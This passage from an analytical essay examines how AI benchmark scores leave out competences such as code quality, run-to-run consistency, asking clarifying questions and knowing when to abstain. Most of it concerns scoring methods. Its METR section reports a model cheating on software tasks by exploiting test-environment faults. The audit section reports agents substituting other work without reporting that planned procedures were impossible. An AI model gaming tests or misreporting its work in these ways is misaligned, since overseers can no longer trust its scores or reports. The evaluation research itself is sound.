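The correlations are high partly because the models are so different from one another. They include pairs that nobody choosing an assistant today would compare, such as a model from 2019 and one from 2025. Epoch AI cites METR's Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete and covers models from GPT-2 XL to Claude Opus 4.5. Models this far apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. According to Epoch AI, this helps explain why some benchmarks correlate highly even though current models differ on them.

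Statisticians call this effect restriction of range, because a correlation usually shrinks within a group whose members are more alike. Suppose that each competence is the sum of a general ability and an independent part of its own. If the general ability has four times the variance of each independent part, the correlation between the competences is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Among systems whose general ability has half that standard deviation, the correlation is 0.5, and halving the standard deviation again lowers it to 0.2. The share of misordered pairs rises from 10% to 17% and then to 22%.

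Even in the full population, the errors are concentrated among systems with similar scores. If X and Y matter equally and the two systems' scores differ by d standard deviations, the chance that the score has them in the wrong order is

Φ(−d √((1 + r) / (2(1 − r)))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The table gives the result for r = 0.8.

| Gap between the two scores, in standard deviations | Chance that the order is wrong |
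|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% |
| 0.25 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 1 | 2% |

The average of 10% is therefore a poor guide to a choice between two leading products whose scores are a point or two apart. That choice may be close to random even though the competences are strongly correlated.

The Human Development Index is a good illustration because its dimensions are all on record. Foster and colleagues found that 69.8% of the 15,576 pairs of countries in the 2004 data were fully robust, but only 4 of the 45 pairs among the top ten countries were. Comparisons of a country with its own past can also depend on the weights. Seth and McGillivray (2016), in *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness*, found that more than two-thirds of countries' improvements between 1980 and 2013 did not hold up under the alternative weights they considered. A developer that compares successive versions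 of one product faces a similar problem.

*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 40 language model benchmarks, using results up to January 2024. The benchmarks agreed less about models next to each other in rank than about models drawn at random, and they almost never agreed on the top three. Some of this disagreement must be noise. Correlations based on few models are also unstable. The agreement between two of the benchmarks ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models were included.

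*Benchmark^2* (2026) measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the rankings disagree on (1 − τ)/2 of the pairs. AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a τ of about 0.62 to 0.71 with other mathematics benchmarks, so its ranking disagreed with theirs on roughly 15% to 19% of pairs even though they all test the same subject.

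Agreement can be much lower across subjects. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) tested models in conversations of several turns in European languages and compared the ranking of five of them with their rankings on three other benchmarks. Its ranking disagreed on two of the ten pairs of models with LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. It disagreed on three pairs with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on five with BrowseComp, a test of web research, which is no better than chance. Five models are too few to establish how strongly these competences are correlated in general. But the BrowseComp results would not help a company choose among these five for customer service in several European languages.

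Only some of these disagreements are rank reversals that matter to the buyer. If the score is one of the two benchmarks and the buyer cares equally about both, the score ranks a pair wrongly only when the other benchmark shows the larger gap. That happens in about half of the disagreements if the two benchmarks have equal spreads.

Krakauer offers some evidence that agreement has fallen over time. On four benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven released over the next six months, and 64% among four released after that. Krakauer links the fall to the arrival of models specialised in reasoning. However, four models are too few to confirm this, and models that score near the maximum on an old benchmark can't differ much.

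The general factor persists under range restriction. When Krakauer removed the steady rise in scores with release date, the factor still accounted for 77% of the variation on the five benchmarks, and the average correlation was 0.71. So newer models being better at everything explains only part of the agreement. Model size may explain some of the rest. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* analysed results from a public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor appears to be a proxy for model size. If so, the factor would be less useful to a buyer comparing models of similar size.

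### Competences that nobody has measured

A general factor can cover only competences that have been measured. Correlations among mathematics, coding and science benchmarks don't show whether models that score higher on them also stay within instructions more reliably, and often no good benchmark exists for the omitted competence. Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, has a related limit. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low on it despite being very capable in its field.

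Whether the factor extends to unmeasured competences depends on what causes it. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for the work on each. Benchmark results would look much the same in both worlds, but a competence that no customer asks for and no developer works on would improve in the deep world and might not in the contingent one.

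Epoch AI takes the second component in its data as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. A stronger test would be to measure an unusual competence and see whether it correlates with the general factor. But outsiders don't know what models were trained on, so they can't tell which competences are unusual for a model. Selection may also make new competences look less connected to the general factor than they are, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract attention.

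Recent tests of less familiar abilities suggest an answer between the two extremes. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for language models and found that scores correlated positively with standard benchmarks, but that the tests still measured distinct abilities. In one test, the model searches boxes for hidden tokens and loses marks for reopening boxes it has enough information to rule out. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when a text description accompanied the images, although the text added no new information about the boxes. A text-only benchmark would therefore have missed a large weakness in a strong model.

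*AGC-Bench* (2026) measured creativity in 83 models across six domains. One creativity factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance, and it remained after the analysis controlled for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Models that reason equally well therefore still differ consistently in creativity, and a ranking by reasoning alone would miss those differences.

Neither study settles how closely task completion is related to staying within instructions. Even if one did, a correlation measured over all models would be a poor guide to three close competitors, so the office would have to test both competences on the assistants it is considering. Researchers who compared language models on accuracy and the ability to abstain found reversals in the ranking.

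## How automated evaluations come to leave competences out

Evaluators usually leave a competence out of the score unintentionally, by making a test cheaper, fairer or easier to repeat. For example, they may let a program do the marking or give every model the same written question. They often have good reasons for these choices, and the human judgement that might replace them has gaps too.

### Scoring only what a program can check

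SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark whose tests sometimes reject correct patches, also accepts patches that the software's maintainers would reject. Epoch AI explains that when a model submits a patch, a program runs two sets of tests. Tests in the first set failed before the patch and should now pass, while tests in the second set passed before and should still pass.

In a real project, a maintainer would also read the patch and decide whether to merge it into the project's main code. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested how much this step matters. It had four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects review 296 patches by five AI models. Most of the patches had passed the tests, and together they covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each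 patch.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. The models' adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

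Only some of these rejections come from an omission. Some patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code. The tests are supposed to detect these failures, and more thorough tests could catch more of them. Other patches worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The tests give no credit for readable code, so code quality is an omitted competence.

The study is good evidence that the test score overstates performance, but only weak evidence that the ranking of models changes. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker at code quality than Anthropic's models. It also converted the results into time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5 had a longer horizon than Claude Opus 4 by the tests (39 minutes against 35), but a shorter one by the maintainers' decisions (2 minutes against 4). One would expect a reversal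 in this direction when the score leaves out code quality. However, the tasks cover too narrow a range of lengths for precise estimates, and METR trusts only the general finding that horizons are much shorter by the maintainers' standard.

METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code. Each model had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR also expects that better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

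The tests also have an advantage over the maintainers, since they should give the same patch the same result every time. The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. They rated about 85% of those patches as at least 80% of the way to being ready, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about finishing touches. Their review also left things out, because they couldn't use the project's usual automatic checks and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, since it had not told the models to write any. Even with a human grader, a model would have gained nothing from being good at writing tests for its own code.

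Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that nobody can write down everything maintainers look for, because people can often judge a particular result more easily than they can state the general rule behind the judgement. A written standard contains only the requirements that somebody has already thought of. For example, a company may realise that large refunds need a person's approval only after its AI agent has paid out the first one.

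The same limit applies to rubrics. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) contains 45 tasks in which an AI agent completes an auditor's working papers for an invented company. Each rubric checks about ten points in a working paper, because reviewers in audit firms also examine a sample instead of every cell. Huang and colleagues stress that a working paper that passes may still contain errors in the parts the rubric doesn't check.

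Auditors who read some of the papers noticed a weakness that the score didn't reflect. The agents explained at length how they had arrived at an answer but often left unclear what the evidence showed. They also wrote in fragments and formatted cells badly, which made the papers harder to review. Huang and colleagues recommend that future evaluations assess clarity as well as correctness. They did not rate each model's clarity, so they can't tell whether measuring it would change the ranking.

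Grading a sample of points automatically saves auditors' time. Auditors spent a little over 1,100 hours building the benchmark, including its answers and rubrics, and the researchers then used it to grade 3,960 attempts by eleven models. At half an hour per attempt, having an auditor read them all would have taken another 1,980 hours, and every new model would add more hours.

### Looking at the result and not at how the system reached it

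Many graders examine only the final result. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, created 507 tasks in which an AI agent deals with a simulated customer or employee, for example to change a booking or update an insurance claim. When the conversation ends, programs check whether the company's records contain the right changes and no others. Li and colleagues excluded tasks whose checks depended on the agent's sequence of steps, because there is often more than one correct way to do the job and a grader that required a single sequence would fail good work.

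Because the benchmark grades only the outcome, however, the checks in 477 of its 507 tasks don't cover what the agent finally tells the customer. An agent that processes a refund correctly but gives the customer the wrong amount could still pass most tasks of this kind. The published scores therefore can't show how much the models differ in reporting accurately to customers.

In some jobs, the method matters as well as the result. Auditors are supposed to check a company's figures against independent evidence. Huang and colleagues found that some agents checked the money customers owed against a list of receipts prepared by the company, when they should have used a bank statement. If the company's list is honest, both methods give the same figure, but only the bank statement would expose a dishonest list. A grader that compared only the figures would give both methods the same mark.

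How a system reached its result can also affect what its score means. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks. METR detected more cheating from it than from any other public model it had tested in the same basic set-up. By cheating, METR means improving the result by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

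| How METR counts detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding the attempts | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given; beyond the range the tasks measure reliably |

If cheating counts as success, the score leaves out the competence of working within the rules. Counting it as failure includes that competence, but the score then no longer shows whether the model could have solved the tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated avoids both problems but leaves no data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a model at this level.

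METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the text before publication, though METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions. The figures show that a decision about what counts as success can change a headline number more than twentyfold, but they don't establish that the model performed worse or that its ranking changed.

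### Averaging over repeated runs

AI agents often succeed at a task once and then fail when they try it again. Suppose an evaluator has T tasks, and an agent succeeds at task t with probability pₜ. Three common scores are then

average success = (1/T) Σ pₜ,

success in all k runs = (1/T) Σ pₜᵏ,

success in at least one of k runs = (1/T) Σ [1 − (1 − pₜ)ᵏ].

Two agents can have the same average success rate, say 80%, and differ in consistency. Agent D has an 80% chance of succeeding at each task, while agent E always succeeds at eight tasks out of ten and always fails at the other two. Over ten independent runs, D succeeds every time on only about 11% of tasks, because 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11, while E does so on 80%. Turning D into an agent like E would leave its average unchanged, so consistency meets the definition of an omitted competence for anyone who needs it. A score based on the best of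 ten runs is worse still, because it favours the less consistent agent, giving D almost 100% and E 80%.

Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times per model. The table gives five of the results.

| Model | Average success | Success in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
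| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is 3.6 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on average success but 25 points behind it on success in all 20 runs. The averages have standard errors of about two points, so Sol's lead could be luck, but Astra's lead in consistency is far too large for that. Kimi K3 has almost the same average as Astra but completed far fewer tasks in all 20 runs. A company that chose among these models by average success would learn almost nothing about how consistent they are.

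*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer. An agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten. These figures describe one agent's level of performance and don't compare agents.

How much an average hides depends on the tasks. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) has 467 tasks in which agents make long chains of requests to other software, with later steps depending on earlier ones. Each model attempted every task five times. The models scored between 85.4% and 92.3% when judged by the best of their five attempts, and between 42.2% and 86.1% when all five had to succeed. Even the weakest model could do most of the tasks at least sometimes, so average success differed mainly because some models were more consistent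 than others. The ordinary leaderboard was therefore already mostly a ranking by consistency. An average is more misleading when a model can never do some of the tasks, as with agent E.

A wider study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), suggests that consistency has improved more slowly than accuracy. It tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, running each task five times. Accuracy rose a lot, but the overall measure of reliability, which covers consistency, robustness and how well an agent predicts its own success, rose only slightly. This is evidence that gains in accuracy overstate gains in reliability, though it comes from only two benchmarks and a single way of running the agents on each.

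Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes by averaging (2pₜ − 1)² over the tasks, where pₜ is the agent's success rate on task t. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. On their consistency measures, smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. But an agent that failed every task every time would also get a perfect score for consistent outcomes, so anyone who chose agents by this score alone would ignore whether they can do the tasks.

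Whether consistency matters depends on the real goal. Average success is enough for someone who gives an agent many different tasks, once each, and doesn't care which ones fail. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish agents whose work a person approves from agents that act on their own. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant, but it would be unacceptable where nobody catches the failures. Users of a predictable agent can also learn which tasks to keep for themselves.

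Consistency is also a competence that evaluators could hardly measure without narrow automatic checks. A single careful human review would miss it, and running 507 tasks 20 times each produces 10,140 conversations per model, far more than a panel of experts could read.

### Test situations in which nobody needs the competence

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that some of the inconsistency on OSWorld comes from instructions that have several reasonable interpretations, only one of which the grader accepts. When they rewrote the instructions to make the grader's requirements clearer, the share of tasks on which the GPT-5 agent succeeded in all three runs rose from 45% to 58%. The share reached 63% in another experiment, in which a simulated user explained what was wrong after each failure and let the agent try again up to five times. Removing the randomness in how models choose their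 words improved the results of two models and worsened those of a third.

An assistant in real use could ask what its user meant. In the usual version of the benchmark it has nobody to ask, so the ability to recognise an unclear request and ask about it adds nothing to its score. OpenAI describes a similar problem in coding benchmarks built from real projects. The original problem reports and patches were part of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, but the benchmark replaces each exchange with one instruction and one answer.

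Fixed wording has a similar effect. Rabanser and colleagues had a model rewrite each instruction in five equivalent ways, much as one user might ask to cancel a subscription and another to end a plan. The rewording hurt some models' results considerably more than others'. A benchmark that uses only one wording can't measure how well a model handles such variation.

Adding criteria can't fix a test that gives no chance to show the competence. Krentsel and colleagues separate the gap between what people want and the stated requirements from the gap between the test environment and the real world, and point out that closing one does not close the other. Suppose a medical test should give credit for asking patients about allergies. Adding a criterion for asking won't help if the question already lists the allergies, and using a more realistic patient who mentions them only when asked won't help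 unless the score gives credit for finding out.

The largest of these comparisons between a model on its own and the same model in use also comes from medical advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. Each participant imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. Participants had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they would normally use at home.

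When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the course of action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

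The conversations help explain the loss. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers sampled and read, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the missing details came out later in just seven of those. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. A doctor would ask about symptoms that a patient doesn't think to mention and make clear which possibility matters most, but a model needs neither skill to answer a fixed question when it is given the full scenario.

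The study shows that performance with real people is much lower than one would expect from the models' own scores. The order of the three models changes with the measure, but the study doesn't establish a new ranking.

| Model | Names a relevant condition when alone | Mentions one in conversation | Relevant conditions listed per participant response (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
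| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34 to 0.43 |

Command R+ ranked last when working alone and first in conversation, but its users listed the fewest relevant conditions. None of these changes in ranking is reliable, because the conversation figures have margins of about six points either way and overlap, and the intervals in the last column overlap too.

An evaluator who can't afford human participants might use a second language model to play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants did. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right course of action either in all ten trials or in none, whereas people's choices varied much more. The simulated results only weakly predicted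 people's choices of action and did not predict their success at naming conditions.

Adding a simulated user tests only some of the competences that an evaluation without users leaves out. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, the simulated customer holds back certain facts until the agent asks for them, so the score rewards asking. But the customer is cooperative and has a fixed goal, so the score doesn't measure how well an agent helps people who keep changing their minds, or works out what someone wants when they can't explain it.

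Tests with people have omissions too. The participants were not ill, so the study couldn't measure how well a model helps someone who is frightened or in pain. The scenarios also covered mostly common conditions. The 1,298 participants were paid only about £2,900 in total, but recruiting them and running the conversations took nearly eight weeks in 2024. By the time the results appeared in early 2026, newer models had replaced the ones tested. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether their users will benefit. An automated benchmark can produce results on the day a model is released, even if those results leave something out.

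### Exams written for people

Developers often test models with professional exams, which have agreed answers and a well-understood pass mark. Bean and colleagues compared their participants' results with the models' scores on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, using 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly reached 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. For several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on the matching questions while fewer than 20% of the participants who used it gave the right answer. Across scenarios, exam scores had little relation to how well participants did.

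The exam may still suit doctors, because someone who passes it can almost certainly also hold a conversation, notice that a patient has left something out and explain the same point in simpler words. Medical schools also watch students with patients before letting them practise. A competence that all candidates have to about the same degree can't change their ranking, so examiners lose little by leaving it out. Once the candidates include language models, that competence may vary widely or be missing, but the same exam still leaves it out.

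Accounting offers a similar comparison. Huang and colleagues cite 2024 studies in which language models did well on questions from the US certified public accountant exam. On their own audit tasks, Claude Opus 5.5, the best of eleven much newer models, met every criterion in 69% of attempts, and did so in all eight attempts on only 44% of tasks. Its average mark for individual criteria was 96%, so most of its attempts were nearly right. This is evidence that models perform worse on audit tasks than exam results would suggest, but it doesn't show that their ranking changes, because the exam studies tested different models.

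Some of the failures involved abilities that exams hardly test. Agents sometimes checked only the most obvious document and concluded that the details they needed were unavailable, when another file contained them. Exam questions usually give candidates everything they need, so exams don't test whether candidates keep looking.

In other cases, the information really was missing. One procedure required an auditor to examine transactions dated after the financial year ended, but the files contained none. Some agents examined the current year's transactions instead of recording that they couldn't do the work as planned. A trainee would be expected to leave the item open and explain why, but an exam that scores a blank the same as a wrong answer gives no credit for that.

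## Accuracy scores that ignore knowing when not to answer

Like many exams, most benchmarks of factual questions give a model no credit for either a wrong answer or an abstention such as "I don't know". They report accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. A confident false answer can do users more harm than an abstention, because they may act on it instead of looking elsewhere.

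Hallucinations are plausible but false statements made by an AI model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |

By accuracy, o4-mini is two points better, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. The scores are then

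gpt-5-thinking-mini: 0.22 − 0.26L,

o4-mini: 0.24 − 0.75L.

They are equal when 0.49L = 0.02, or L ≈ 0.04. So gpt-5-thinking-mini is the better model for anyone who considers an error more than about 4% as bad as a correct answer is good. (OpenAI rounded the percentages, so the true figure could be between 2% and 6%.) This calculation applies the general condition for a rank reversal to a 2-point lead in right answers and a 49-point lead in avoiding errors.

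If gpt-5-thinking-mini learned to recognise half of its mistakes and said "I don't know" instead, its error rate would fall to 13% but its accuracy would stay at 22%. Accuracy therefore doesn't measure the ability to recognise likely mistakes. In practice, a model that uses this ability will even lose accuracy, because some of the answers it withholds would have been right.

### Why guessing pays

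Under right-or-wrong grading, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average and an abstention earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best response under such a rule, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. This is because at least one of the finitely many plausible answers must be right, so the test-taker must give at least one of them a positive probability, and guessing that answer has a positive expected score.

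OpenAI gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know. A guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that guesses would get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, and would score higher on accuracy than a model that always admitted it didn't know.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is more than zero when p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if

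p > t, where t = L / (1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds (t) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| ¼ | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

A confidence threshold of t corresponds to a penalty of L = t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer. The 2025 paper pairs a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. On a multiple-choice question with five options, a blind guess scores zero on average if a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point. Kalai and colleagues list several exams that use or have used such penalties, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT.

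An examiner can get the same effect by giving 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from each mark and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −L, so the two versions rank models identically.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the real goal. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out that inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than giving a wrong figure for how much weight a lift can carry. Accuracy scoring, which sets the penalty at zero, suits someone who can check every answer without effort or expense. With a penalty of 1, both models in OpenAI's comparison score below zero (−0.04 and −0.51), so a program that always said "I don't know" would score higher than either.

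### How many benchmarks reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common right-or-wrong grading is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply that contains a falsehood.

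Ten prominent benchmarks are good evidence of what the leading scoreboards rewarded in mid-2025, but not a random sample of all benchmarks. HELM, the project behind one of the leaderboards, also includes tests in which "I don't know" is the right answer. In one, the model is asked who probably planted a bomb and is told only the religions of two people seen running away.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its success rate. Kalai and colleagues argue that this can't replace a penalty for errors. A model that got every question wrong and always stated 0% confidence would have no calibration error.

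Adding one benchmark that penalises errors may do little to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues contrast hallucination with some models' habit of beginning replies with "Certainly". One test can help correct that habit because dropping the word hardly affects other scores, but abstaining more often lowers the score on every benchmark that counts only right answers.

Suppose a developer averages ten benchmarks, and only one of them deducts L points for an error. If the model behaves the same way on all ten, an answer with probability p of being right adds 10p − (1 − p)L to the expected total. This is positive when p > L / (10 + L). With a penalty of 1, the model should guess whenever its chance of being right is above about 9%. If all ten benchmarks had that penalty, it should guess only when the chance is above 50%.

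### Stating the penalty in the question

Benchmarks usually give a model the question but not the marking scheme. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which include in the question how errors and abstentions will be scored. If the penalty for an error is 1, the added text says that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. For plain accuracy, the text says that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

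This changed the result of OpenAI's comparison. Kalai and colleagues reran both models on SimpleQA, first with the questions alone and then with the accuracy rule stated. They call the newer model GPT-5-mini.

| Model | Instructions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told that only right answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
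| o4-mini | Told that only right answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini is 4.6 points less accurate than o4-mini without instructions, but 1.6 points more accurate with them. Both differences are too large to plausibly be due to chance. So o4-mini led without instructions because GPT-5-mini was answering as if errors were penalized, not because o4-mini knew more. The grading rule didn't penalize errors, but nobody had told GPT-5-mini that.

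The rerun also suggests that GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. When it had to guess, its abstention rate fell by about 62 percentage points, while its right answers rose by 5.8 points and its wrong ones by 55.9. So only about 9% of the answers it had withheld were right, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to give. The 9% figure is approximate because a model can also change its other answers between runs.

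Stating the accuracy rule makes the comparison of knowledge fairer, but the score still leaves out the ability to judge when to abstain. Measuring that ability requires a stated penalty for wrong answers that is above zero. Stating the penalty also lets a model adjust its caution to match, so one model may do best at every penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does best under one penalty and a bolder model under another.

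A model that states its confidence makes it possible to calculate its score at every threshold at once. Suppose it has confidence q in its answer, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Under the version with a reward for abstaining, the model answers and earns Y when q is above t, and otherwise abstains and earns t. Its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

qY + (1 − q²)/2 = ½ [1 + Y − (Y − q)²].

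The last term, (Y − q)², is the Brier penalty for the stated confidence. Testing at every threshold therefore rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence. For any answer, the model scores best by stating its actual confidence.

Open rubrics have limits, several of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Chatbot users rarely say how sure the model should be before it answers, so a hidden scoring rule is closer to ordinary use, where the model has to judge how much an error would matter. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained also leaves no place for a useful hedge, such as "probably 1987, but check". An open rubric also gives credit for following scoring instructions, a skill that doesn't help users who never give them.

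### A check that prevents errors but lowers accuracy

Kalai and colleagues tested whether scores would encourage developers to use one of the many methods for reducing hallucinations. In their method, a model answers the same question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it says "I don't know".

They tried this in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each cell of the table gives the model's average score without the check, followed by its score with it.

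| Model | Hidden rule, L = 0 | Hidden rule, L = 1 | Stated rule, L = 0 | Stated rule, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, and the check lowers it for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the error rates, which fell from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. Each of the four models scores higher overall with the check once the penalty for an error passes a threshold, which is somewhere between a quarter and a half of the credit for a right answer.

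When the model was told the scoring rule, the check improved every score, even at a penalty of zero. But at zero the instructions said never to abstain, so when the model's two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of saying "I don't know". The gains were only one or two points. The experiment therefore doesn't show that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy once the model is told the rule. The stronger result is that the check improves the score at a penalty of 1 whether or not the model is told about the penalty.

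Kalai and colleagues did not intend the table as a comparison of the four models, which they ran on default settings without equalising costs. It still shows how hidden rules can confuse such a comparison. Without the check, Claude Opus 4.5 came last on accuracy but second under a hidden penalty of 1, because it abstained on about a third of the questions while the others rarely did. When the models were told about the penalty, the others became more careful and Claude Opus 4.5 came last again. Scores under the hidden penalty had partly reflected each model's default caution, which matters to users who give no instructions, and partly its ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

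At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering. At a penalty of 9, a negative score means that more than a tenth of the model's answers were wrong, although its instructions were to answer only when at least 90% sure. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough, since telling a model the rule doesn't give it the ability to judge its own answers.

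### Scores of newer models

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a benchmark that penalises errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating, Cameron and Hill-Smith, introduced it as a test of whether models can recall facts and abstain when they don't know the answer. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The net score, which runs from −100 to 100, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

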